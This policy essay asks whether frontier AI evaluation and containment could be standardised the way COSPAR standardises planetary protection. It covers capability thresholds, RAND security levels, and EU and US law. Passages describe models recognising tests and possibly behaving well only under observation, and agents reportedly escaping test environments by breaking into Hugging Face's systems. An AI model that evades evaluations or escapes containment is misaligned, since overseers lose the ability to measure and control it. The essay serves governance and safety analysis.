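The time horizon is probably the nearest thing AI has to a spore count. It is measured in human working time, so evaluators can replace the tasks without changing the unit. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR, the Californian evaluation group, uses different tasks, mostly in software engineering, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The similar figures are some evidence that the measure doesn't depend entirely on the choice of tasks.

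But the estimates are weakest for the most capable models, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on those six.

### Where developers' thresholds agree

Developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are broadly similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) each describe two levels of concern.

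| | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it | The model replaces scarce expertise, so a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| OpenAI | "High": the model gives meaningful help to novices who want to create a known threat | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people |

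OpenAI and Anthropic both worry first about amateurs with known weapons and then about experts with new ones. A scientific body could build on that, but the companies use different baselines. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Neither threshold includes a test score, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

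This vagueness is common. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. It found that the thresholds were mostly qualitative, that companies defined them differently for the same risk, and that few companies justified their choices. Some companies have one threshold for each kind of risk and others have several, and it is unclear whether one company's levels match another's. In April 2026, Google made its *Frontier Safety Framework* more complicated by adding "tracked" capability levels to its existing critical ones.

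The developers' agreement therefore resembles Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty without COSPAR's limits. Two careful developers could test the same model today and disagree about whether it crosses what looks like the same threshold.

### An illustrative table for AI

COSPAR's table combines a destination with a type of mission. An AI version could combine a model's ability with the type of release. The table below is an invented example for cyberattack, and no organisation has proposed it. Its middle rows borrow the levels of experience in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Evaluators would measure ability with the model's safeguards turned off.

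| What the model can do | Developer's own use | Vetted customers | Public, with safeguards | Weights that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails beginners' tasks | I | I | I | I |
| Completes tasks for people with under a year's experience | I | II | II | III |
| Completes tasks that usually take ten years' experience | III | III | IV | V |
| Breaks into a well-secured company network unaided | IV | IV | V | Not allowed |

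Category I would require only a short notice. Category II would add standard tests and a published report, and Category III would add safeguards that outsiders have tested. Category IV would add outside evaluators and stronger protection for the model's weights, and Category V would add an independent review before release.

A developer could look up its category in a minute, as a mission planner can. But the table runs into trouble quickly.

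The columns overlap, because a developer can release one model on several sets of terms. OpenAI applies stricter limits on cyber assistance to accounts it considers higher risk, so its Astra model belongs in more than one column. Safeguards also vary in quality. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Both would count as "public, with safeguards", although Sol failed to refuse nearly five times as often. A fair table would need to measure the safeguards separately, with a standard for that measurement.

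The column for a developer's own use may not be the safest, although it looks that way. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was still testing them. A lander cannot contaminate Mars while it is in the cleanroom, so COSPAR can wait until launch to apply most of its limits. OpenAI's framework already reflects this difference by requiring safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level.

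A model's risk also changes after its release. Users can give it better tools, which may move it into a higher category, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Restricting a model achieves much less once anyone can download a similar one. According to AISI, models with downloadable weights trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests, and the gap has since narrowed. The right category for a model therefore depends partly on when it is assessed.

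A model's cyber skills have benefits as well as risks, unlike spores on a lander. AISI notes that recent models have helped defenders become much better at finding vulnerabilities. A strict category could keep a model from people who would use it to repair their systems.

Finally, models move through the table's rows too fast. By AISI's account, the best models handled beginner-level cyber tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level tasks in 2025. In December 2026, AISI reported that two models had done what the bottom row describes. The table would already need a new row, whereas the Moon has moved up only one contamination category in about half a century.

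### Scores that depend on effort

COSPAR's spore test always uses the same heat, nutrient gel and waiting time. AI evaluators have to decide how many tokens a model may use, and their choice can greatly change the result. AISI finds that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon. On its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens. It found that the performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

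Small changes to a model matter too. An early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete a range called Cooling Tower, but a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator would not have learned of the change from the product name, which stayed the same.

A standard could fix the effort spent on each test, as AISI does to keep its results comparable over time. The spore test is also artificial, but it works as long as spores remain a reasonable guide to the other microbes on the lander. AI evaluations lack that stability because recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. Scores under a fixed limit would therefore understate the abilities of each generation of models by more than the last. The body that set the limit would have to keep raising it, and each increase would break the comparison with earlier scores.

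### Models that recognise tests

Unlike spores being counted, an AI model might behave differently when it is tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

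The problem affects some results more than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the simulation. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may not have used it. Tests of what a model is inclined to do are the most vulnerable, because a deceptive model would also behave well under observation. A standard for dangerous abilities could therefore be less affected than one for honesty or obedience, but it would have to treat a low score as weaker evidence than a high one. COSPAR has never had to make that distinction with spore counts.

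### Tests that run out

Evaluators also need tests that the best models sometimes fail. On AISI's six longest tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, even with the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them and solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit. These results show that both models can complete the hardest tasks, but not how much harder a task they could manage.

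noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post by a technology company, gives a similar example. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%. Some of the difference may come from old flaws appearing in the model's training data, in which case the original score measured memory as well as skill.

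Some tests are still hard enough to measure what models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that involve real software and hardware. The company grades these challenges by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These grades do not match the models' results. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither solved the elite challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol's next-worst results were on the easy ones. AISI likewise finds that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. A threshold such as "passes hard tasks" could therefore mean something different for each model.

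### From a score to a probability

A perfect test would still leave open how much danger a given score represents. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Other fields already have risk thresholds:

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mars missions (COSPAR panel's 2026 proposal) | One mission contaminates Mars | 1 in 10,000 over 50 years |
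| British nuclear power | A member of the public dies | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| US aviation | A failure prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| Frontier AI | None agreed | None agreed |

The shared figure of 1 in 10,000 is misleading because the units differ. COSPAR's limit comes to about 1 in 500,000 a year if spread evenly over 50 years.

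At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by capability or by estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers have mostly chosen capability. This is understandable because estimates of AI risk are "still highly unreliable".

To estimate the chance that a model causes a serious cyberattack, a developer would have to know how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would get past its safeguards, how much its help would add to what they could do anyway, and how well the victims would defend themselves. Capability evaluations help estimate only how much the model's help would add, and tests of safeguards help estimate how often people would get past them. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write detailed scenarios that name the attacker, the weaknesses and the likely damage. These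 scenarios make the assumptions explicit, but developers still need another way to estimate the probabilities.

COSPAR had the same trouble in the 1970s with the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars. The problem may be worse for AI, because human attackers, unlike microbes, deliberately change their methods.

Koessler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for their decisions. They argue that an explicit risk limit would make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is acceptable. But it would also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates.

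COSPAR's spore limits work in a similar way, but COSPAR could take them from Viking, a mission that scientists already considered clean enough. No AI model is already considered safe enough to serve as that kind of reference. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to do so. COSPAR's scientists could decide this themselves in 1964 because their own research was the main thing at risk. A committee of scientists would have far less standing to decide how many deaths from an AI-assisted attack the public should accept.

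### Tests that last for months

The UK institute's latest result shows how little time a standards body might have. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

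On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

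The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. But an earlier model failed on the same range, so the jump in ability is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

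A committee that worked at COSPAR's speed would approve limits for models that were no longer in use. COSPAR took more than three years to revise its rules for icy worlds. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in three years. AISI warns that this trend is not a forecast, though Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded it.

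### Fixing the method and updating the tests

The body would not have to approve every test. It could set rules for how evaluators choose tasks, how much effort they put in, and how they score and report the results, while government institutes replaced the tasks as models improved. COSPAR similarly leaves the engineering to the space agencies.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. The rebuilt ExploitBench kept the original's purpose but changed the flaws, and it could again separate strong models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, using ExploitBench (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Two governments can evidently agree on a test and apply it to a model from a third country.

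New tasks make old scores hard to compare. Evaluators can get round this by running older models on the new test, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but developers would have to keep those models available. A threshold based on how long tasks take people would also carry over to new tasks better than a percentage on one benchmark, but timing people on long tasks is difficult. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and a test with month-long tasks would need experts who could spare a month for each.

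Even quick updates may not be enough, since Zero Energy took five months to build and was beaten on the first attempt. A body could instead reverse the burden of proof, as COSPAR does for missions to icy worlds. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August 2026, when internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, then unreleased, led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under such a rule, a test that every model passes is still useful, because passing it puts the model in the higher category until its developer proves otherwise.

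The drawback is that every frontier model might soon be in the top category, distinguished only by type of release. Developers would also need to know what counts as proof. Anthropic's policy now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It suggests that standards organisations and auditors could review these arguments. A scientific body could specify what a convincing argument must contain, such as the effort behind each test and evidence that the model showed its full capabilities. Reviewers would then have to judge an argument rather than check a count, much as they would with NASA's contamination models for Mars, and they could reasonably disagree.

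## Could containment of AI models be standardised?

Containment is probably easier to standardise than evaluation, because an inspector can check whether a security control exists. The research institute RAND published five security levels in 2024, which are the closest thing AI has to COSPAR's categories. But developers decide for themselves which level a model needs and whether they have reached it. Security controls also cannot contain a model whose weights anyone can download.

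### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers focused on protecting a model's weights. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of computing and data, but a thief can run a stolen copy cheaply and without the developer's monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than a model's design, because they take up terabytes of storage, while an engineer can memorise the design.

RAND (2024) built the levels in four steps, with advice from about 30 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials:

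1. The researchers defined five classes of attacker by their people, time, money and existing access.
2. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods in the real world.
3. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).
4. The researchers assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks.

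| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with access | Searches for hidden devices, an insider threat programme |
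| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage cut off from outside networks |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the other levels, saying only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no developer could yet build one.

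The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some considered the weights insecure unless the developer cut that number to a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

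COSPAR's policy and RAND's levels both come from nongovernmental experts and attach measures to a handful of categories. Mission planners can look up which category applies in COSPAR's table, but RAND does not specify which models need which level. RAND describes its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". To turn them into a containment standard, a scientific body would have to specify which model abilities require which level of protection.

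### Who uses the levels?

So far, developers have supplied that link themselves, in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such frameworks. Google and Anthropic both refer to RAND's levels, but neither unconditionally promises to reach one.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended that the whole frontier AI field adopt a minimum security level for each of DeepMind's critical capability levels. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google explained in a footnote that its security levels follow RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. Google might therefore claim to match SL2 without having every control RAND lists for it.

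In April 2026 Google raised its recommended security to "Security Level 2+" for models that could help people cause serious harm, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This is SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. However, Google can accept lower security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer used that rule, they could all settle on weak security.

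In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says it thinks security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" would probably be necessary for models that could replace leading weapons specialists or automate AI research. But it says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of misuse. For automated research, it plans "moonshot" projects to find new ways to resist the best-resourced attackers.

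Governments have done less with the levels. RAND drew on government standards when it wrote them. SL3 includes a set of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and SL4 includes the strictest federal standard for cloud services. In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) concluded that the US government would need new legislation to enforce security standards on AI developers. Developers use RAND's levels as a common vocabulary but are free to ignore them, so the levels are somewhere between expert advice and a reference standard.

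The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to write a more exact standard. It brings together security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), specifies what SL5 would add to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The contributors acknowledged in the draft include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief.

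The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. It aims to make it possible, by 2028 or 2029, for a developer to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The drafting process resembles COSPAR's panel more than RAND's original project did, because people from the organisations that would have to comply helped write the text. But the draft doesn't commit any of those organisations to using it.

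### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels, combine security with other safeguards. The first version, from September 2023, put harmless systems such as a chess program at ASL-1 and the language models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic later divided ASL-3 into two standards. The Deployment Standard limits what users can get a model to do, and the Security Standard protects the weights from theft. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to upgrade to one or both. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not upgrade in time.

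Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established this. For deployment, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers, and it let trusted users apply for exemptions. It also paid outsiders to find ways round the classifiers. Its security measures included a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights.

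The activation shows that a company will sometimes accept the burden of a higher level before it is certain that it needs to. It is weaker evidence that a scientific body could get the same result, because Anthropic wrote the levels, tested its own model and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic has also made the levels less central. Since February 2026 it has recommended that developers across the industry make a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of assigning the model an ASL. The company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Laboratories can rely on biosafety levels partly because no single laboratory can rewrite them, whereas Anthropic changed the role of its levels by publishing a new version of its policy.

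### Two incidents in October 2026

Two security breaches that came to light in October 2026 give some idea of what RAND's levels would cover. Neither seems to have exposed model weights.

The first breach was at Anthropic, where the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered internal business systems in under 12 hours through flaws in other companies' software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) reports that the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages between staff. Anthropic replied that the agents had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its own monitoring had caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and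 that it had blocked the access the same day.

RAND's levels cover this route. SL2 requires a developer to review its suppliers' security, and SL3 requires the suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. Anthropic's own recommendations mention central control of outside applications as a likely precaution against opportunistic theft. The intrusion therefore suggests a gap in the kind of control SL3 requires, but it does not show that a thief could have taken the weights. RAND counts an attack as successful only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and outsiders cannot judge whether anything in those staff messages would have done so.

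The case also exposes a weakness in how RAND defines attackers. RAND classifies them by people, time and money, but AI agents can replace much of the human labour. RAND's amateurs have a budget of $1,000, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against AISI's hardest simulated network cost about $50. The definitions could still work if a standards body treated them as descriptions of what an attacker can do, but it would have to keep revising the measures at each level.

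The second breach was at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the prosecutors' account, staff found a recorder around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It had been there for about two days. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Officials believe the device was meant to record conversations about the company's technology (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)). OpenAI dismissed the engineer, whose defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

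If the allegations are true, this was an insider attack, which SL3 is meant to stop. SL3 also calls for routine searches for unauthorised devices, but RAND lists those searches among the measures that protect the place where the weights are kept. A recorder in a conference room could pick up an idea for training a better model, though it could not copy terabytes of weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a more recent RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), covers that kind of theft and sets out five further levels for protecting the techniques behind AI models. Its experts were most worried about leaks through people, including staff who say too much in casual conversation. Hidden microphones are a minor concern for weights but a major one for techniques. A company could reach a high level for its weights and a low one for its techniques, so a containment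 standard would have to state which it protects.

### Models that get out by themselves

RAND's 2024 security levels address people stealing model weights. A containment standard would also have to prevent models from escaping during tests, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The SL5 draft deals with part of this problem. It treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. It specifies a network with no connection to the outside world, and experiments run by AI models take place in confined areas, separate from the computers that hold the weights. However, the draft doesn't yet include any measures designed specifically for misaligned models. It is also meant only for the few models that need SL5, and developers test many others.

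A simpler rule could apply to every test of a dangerous ability. It could, for example, forbid any connection to outside systems that the testers have not listed in advance, and require someone outside the test team to check for unlisted connections before the test begins. COSPAR similarly requires a mission returning from Mars to break the chain of contact with the planet.

Isolation creates a problem for AI tests that Mars missions do not face. An agent that normally works on the internet may perform worse without it, so a well-contained test may underestimate what the agent can do. Ideally, the same body would write the rules for both testing and containment, because a stricter rule for one can weaken the other.

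### What could an inspector check?

Security controls avoid some of the problems that make evaluations hard to standardise. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, but a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. An inspector can count the people with access to the weights, check laptops for copies and measure how fast data can leave. A developer that fails can fix the fault and request another inspection, much as engineers clean and retest a lander that has too many spores.

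Like spore counts, though, controls are only a proxy. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so one forgotten copy of the weights can undermine all the other controls. A lack of known thefts is also weak evidence of security, because advanced attackers often stay hidden for years. RAND therefore includes attempted break-ins in its checks. At SL3, the developer must hire an elite outside team to attack its systems and give the team access to their design and code.

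No developer appears to have published an outside assessment confirming that it meets a particular RAND security level. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a contributor to the SL5 draft gave only a personal estimate of companies' security levels, because none of them state theirs publicly. The speaker added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. A developer that allowed this would not meet SL2.

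Google uses penetration testing on its security, in which specialists try to break in, but its framework does not promise to publish the results. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief would accredit its buildings. National space agencies also certify their own missions, but they answer to governments that have signed the Outer Space Treaty.

Secrecy makes outside checks harder. A detailed public account of a developer's defences would help attackers, and RAND's SL4 requires the developer to restrict sensitive details of how it protects the weights, so a company that meets it can show the public less. Ziosi and colleagues found that some safety frameworks let companies withhold information for security reasons, and that the frameworks differ in when they bring in outsiders and how much those outsiders may do.

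Other industries handle this by letting inspectors see what the public cannot. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched how an industry certificate for AI developers might work:

1. The developer registers its model and assesses its own security.
2. An independent auditor inspects the developer.
3. A committee reviews the audit.
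4. A public register lists the developer as certified, without revealing its defences.

Mitch and colleagues expected only moderate security and compliance from such a scheme, because developers could decline to join and the standard might have to be lenient to attract them. The scheme would still give buyers and governments more evidence than a company's own assurances. A scientific body could write the inspection criteria, and auditors with security clearances could carry out the inspections.

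### Weights that anyone can download

Containment works only while the developer controls every copy. Once the weights are public, RAND sees no value in securing any particular copy. According to RAND, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

Developers also publish weights on purpose. Under Google's framework, security can count as adequate if the company judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. Such releases help researchers and smaller companies, and they can be useful to defenders as well as attackers.

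Securing one company's model achieves less if another company releases the weights of a similar one. Downloadable models trail the best ones by only months, so keeping a dangerous model at SL4 may delay the spread of its capabilities by less than a year. That delay could still be useful if software companies used it to fix the flaws such a model could exploit. Attackers may not need to steal the weights, since they can train their own model on the answers of a model they can use.

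Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them, just as nobody could collect the microbes that a dirty lander had spread on Mars. COSPAR therefore applies its contamination limits before launch, and an AI containment standard would likewise need a rule about which weights developers may publish. Security engineers could not write that rule alone, because it depends on how much risk the public should accept in return for open models.

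## Which laws could make an AI standard a requirement?

The European Union's AI Act provides the legal basis most like COSPAR's. It places general duties on the developers of the most powerful models, and a voluntary code drafted by independent experts explains how to meet them. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Congress is considering a similar federal duty. Each of these laws binds only companies that operate in one jurisdiction. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty gives governments a shared duty that COSPAR's standards spell out, but no treaty does this for AI.

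| Hook | Role of outside standards | Status in early December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standard | Regulators presume that a company following it complies | None for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Signatories can use it to show compliance | In use since August 2025 | As above |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must describe how they incorporate standards | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
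| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers would describe how they incorporate "widely-accepted" practices, above a federal minimum | Bill, not passed | None yet |

### The EU's duties and its harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest of these duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity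 protection".

These duties cover both evaluation and containment, but the Act doesn't define "adequate" or name the protocols. That leaves a gap much like the one the Outer Space Treaty left with "harmful contamination". The Act also specifies who may fill the gap, which the treaty does not. One way is a harmonised standard, which gets its legal effect in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write it. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC.
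2. Their joint committee on AI drafts the text. Its members come from national standards bodies, and many of the experts work for companies.
3. The Commission assesses the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Anyone who meets the standard is then "presumed to be in conformity with" the legal requirements that it covers.

A harmonised standard is voluntary in the EU, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law unless the regulator shows otherwise, while a company that doesn't has to prove compliance by other means. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. COSPAR's policy has never had that status anywhere.

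A law that relies on an unwritten standard can be delayed while the standard is written. The European Commission asked for AI standards in 2023, with a deadline in April 2025, and the committee writing them missed it. The first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, came out that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that the standards were meant to support, partly because the standards were not ready.

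The 2023 request also concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, in areas such as hiring and credit, rather than general-purpose models. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. EU law allows only three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI) to write one, so a scientific body would have to persuade one of their committees to adopt its text.

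### The code of practice

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, to lead the drafting. One was Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups took part, and developers had their own workshops with the drafters. The final text came out in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states judged it adequate a few weeks later.

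The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, define measurable levels of risk, evaluate their models against those levels and state which attackers their security is meant to stop. In most cases they must also bring in outside evaluators.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories, which matters because many of the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese.

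Refusing to sign did not free Meta from the Act's duties, which the Commission enforces and which apply to everyone who offers such a model in the EU. A developer that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission has warned that it may send non-signatories more requests for information. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Its power to fine developers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will act.

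NASA has a similar arrangement, treating COSPAR's policy as one accepted way to meet a treaty duty. In both cases the law sets a vague duty, experts outside government supply the detail, and anyone who prefers a different method has to justify it. The EU's version is stronger in one respect, because the Act's duty falls directly on the companies that build the models, while the treaty's falls on states.

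The code is weaker in content than COSPAR's policy. COSPAR sets spore limits for Mars landers, whereas under the code each developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so two signatories could comply fully with quite different thresholds. The code's expert group was also temporary, and the Commission's AI Office is responsible for updating the text, whereas COSPAR's panel still meets and revises its own.

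### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". These requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

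The clause on standards only requires a developer to describe its approach. The developer could choose any standard, or perhaps explain that it had found none suitable. The requirement to "comply with" the framework is stronger. If a developer promised in its framework to meet a particular standard, breaking that promise would violate state law, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation.

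SB 53 could therefore make a scientific body's standard binding, without further legislation, on each company that wrote it into its framework. But the law also gives companies a reason not to include a standard, because a precise promise, such as reaching one of RAND's security levels by a given date, is easier to enforce than a vague one. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

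New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have needed some measure of what was unreasonable, and a published scientific threshold could have provided one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act drops the prohibition and follows California's approach, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of California's 15 days, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

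### Federal law and attempts to override the states

No federal statute requires frontier developers to test or contain their models. Most of the political effort in Washington has been over whether states may impose such requirements. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

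In June 2026, House members from both parties drafted a compromise, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), counted three state laws on frontier developers that the draft might have overridden. The draft would also have written CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, into law. TensorFeed, a site that tracks AI bills, objected that this would replace California's fines with voluntary federal standards.

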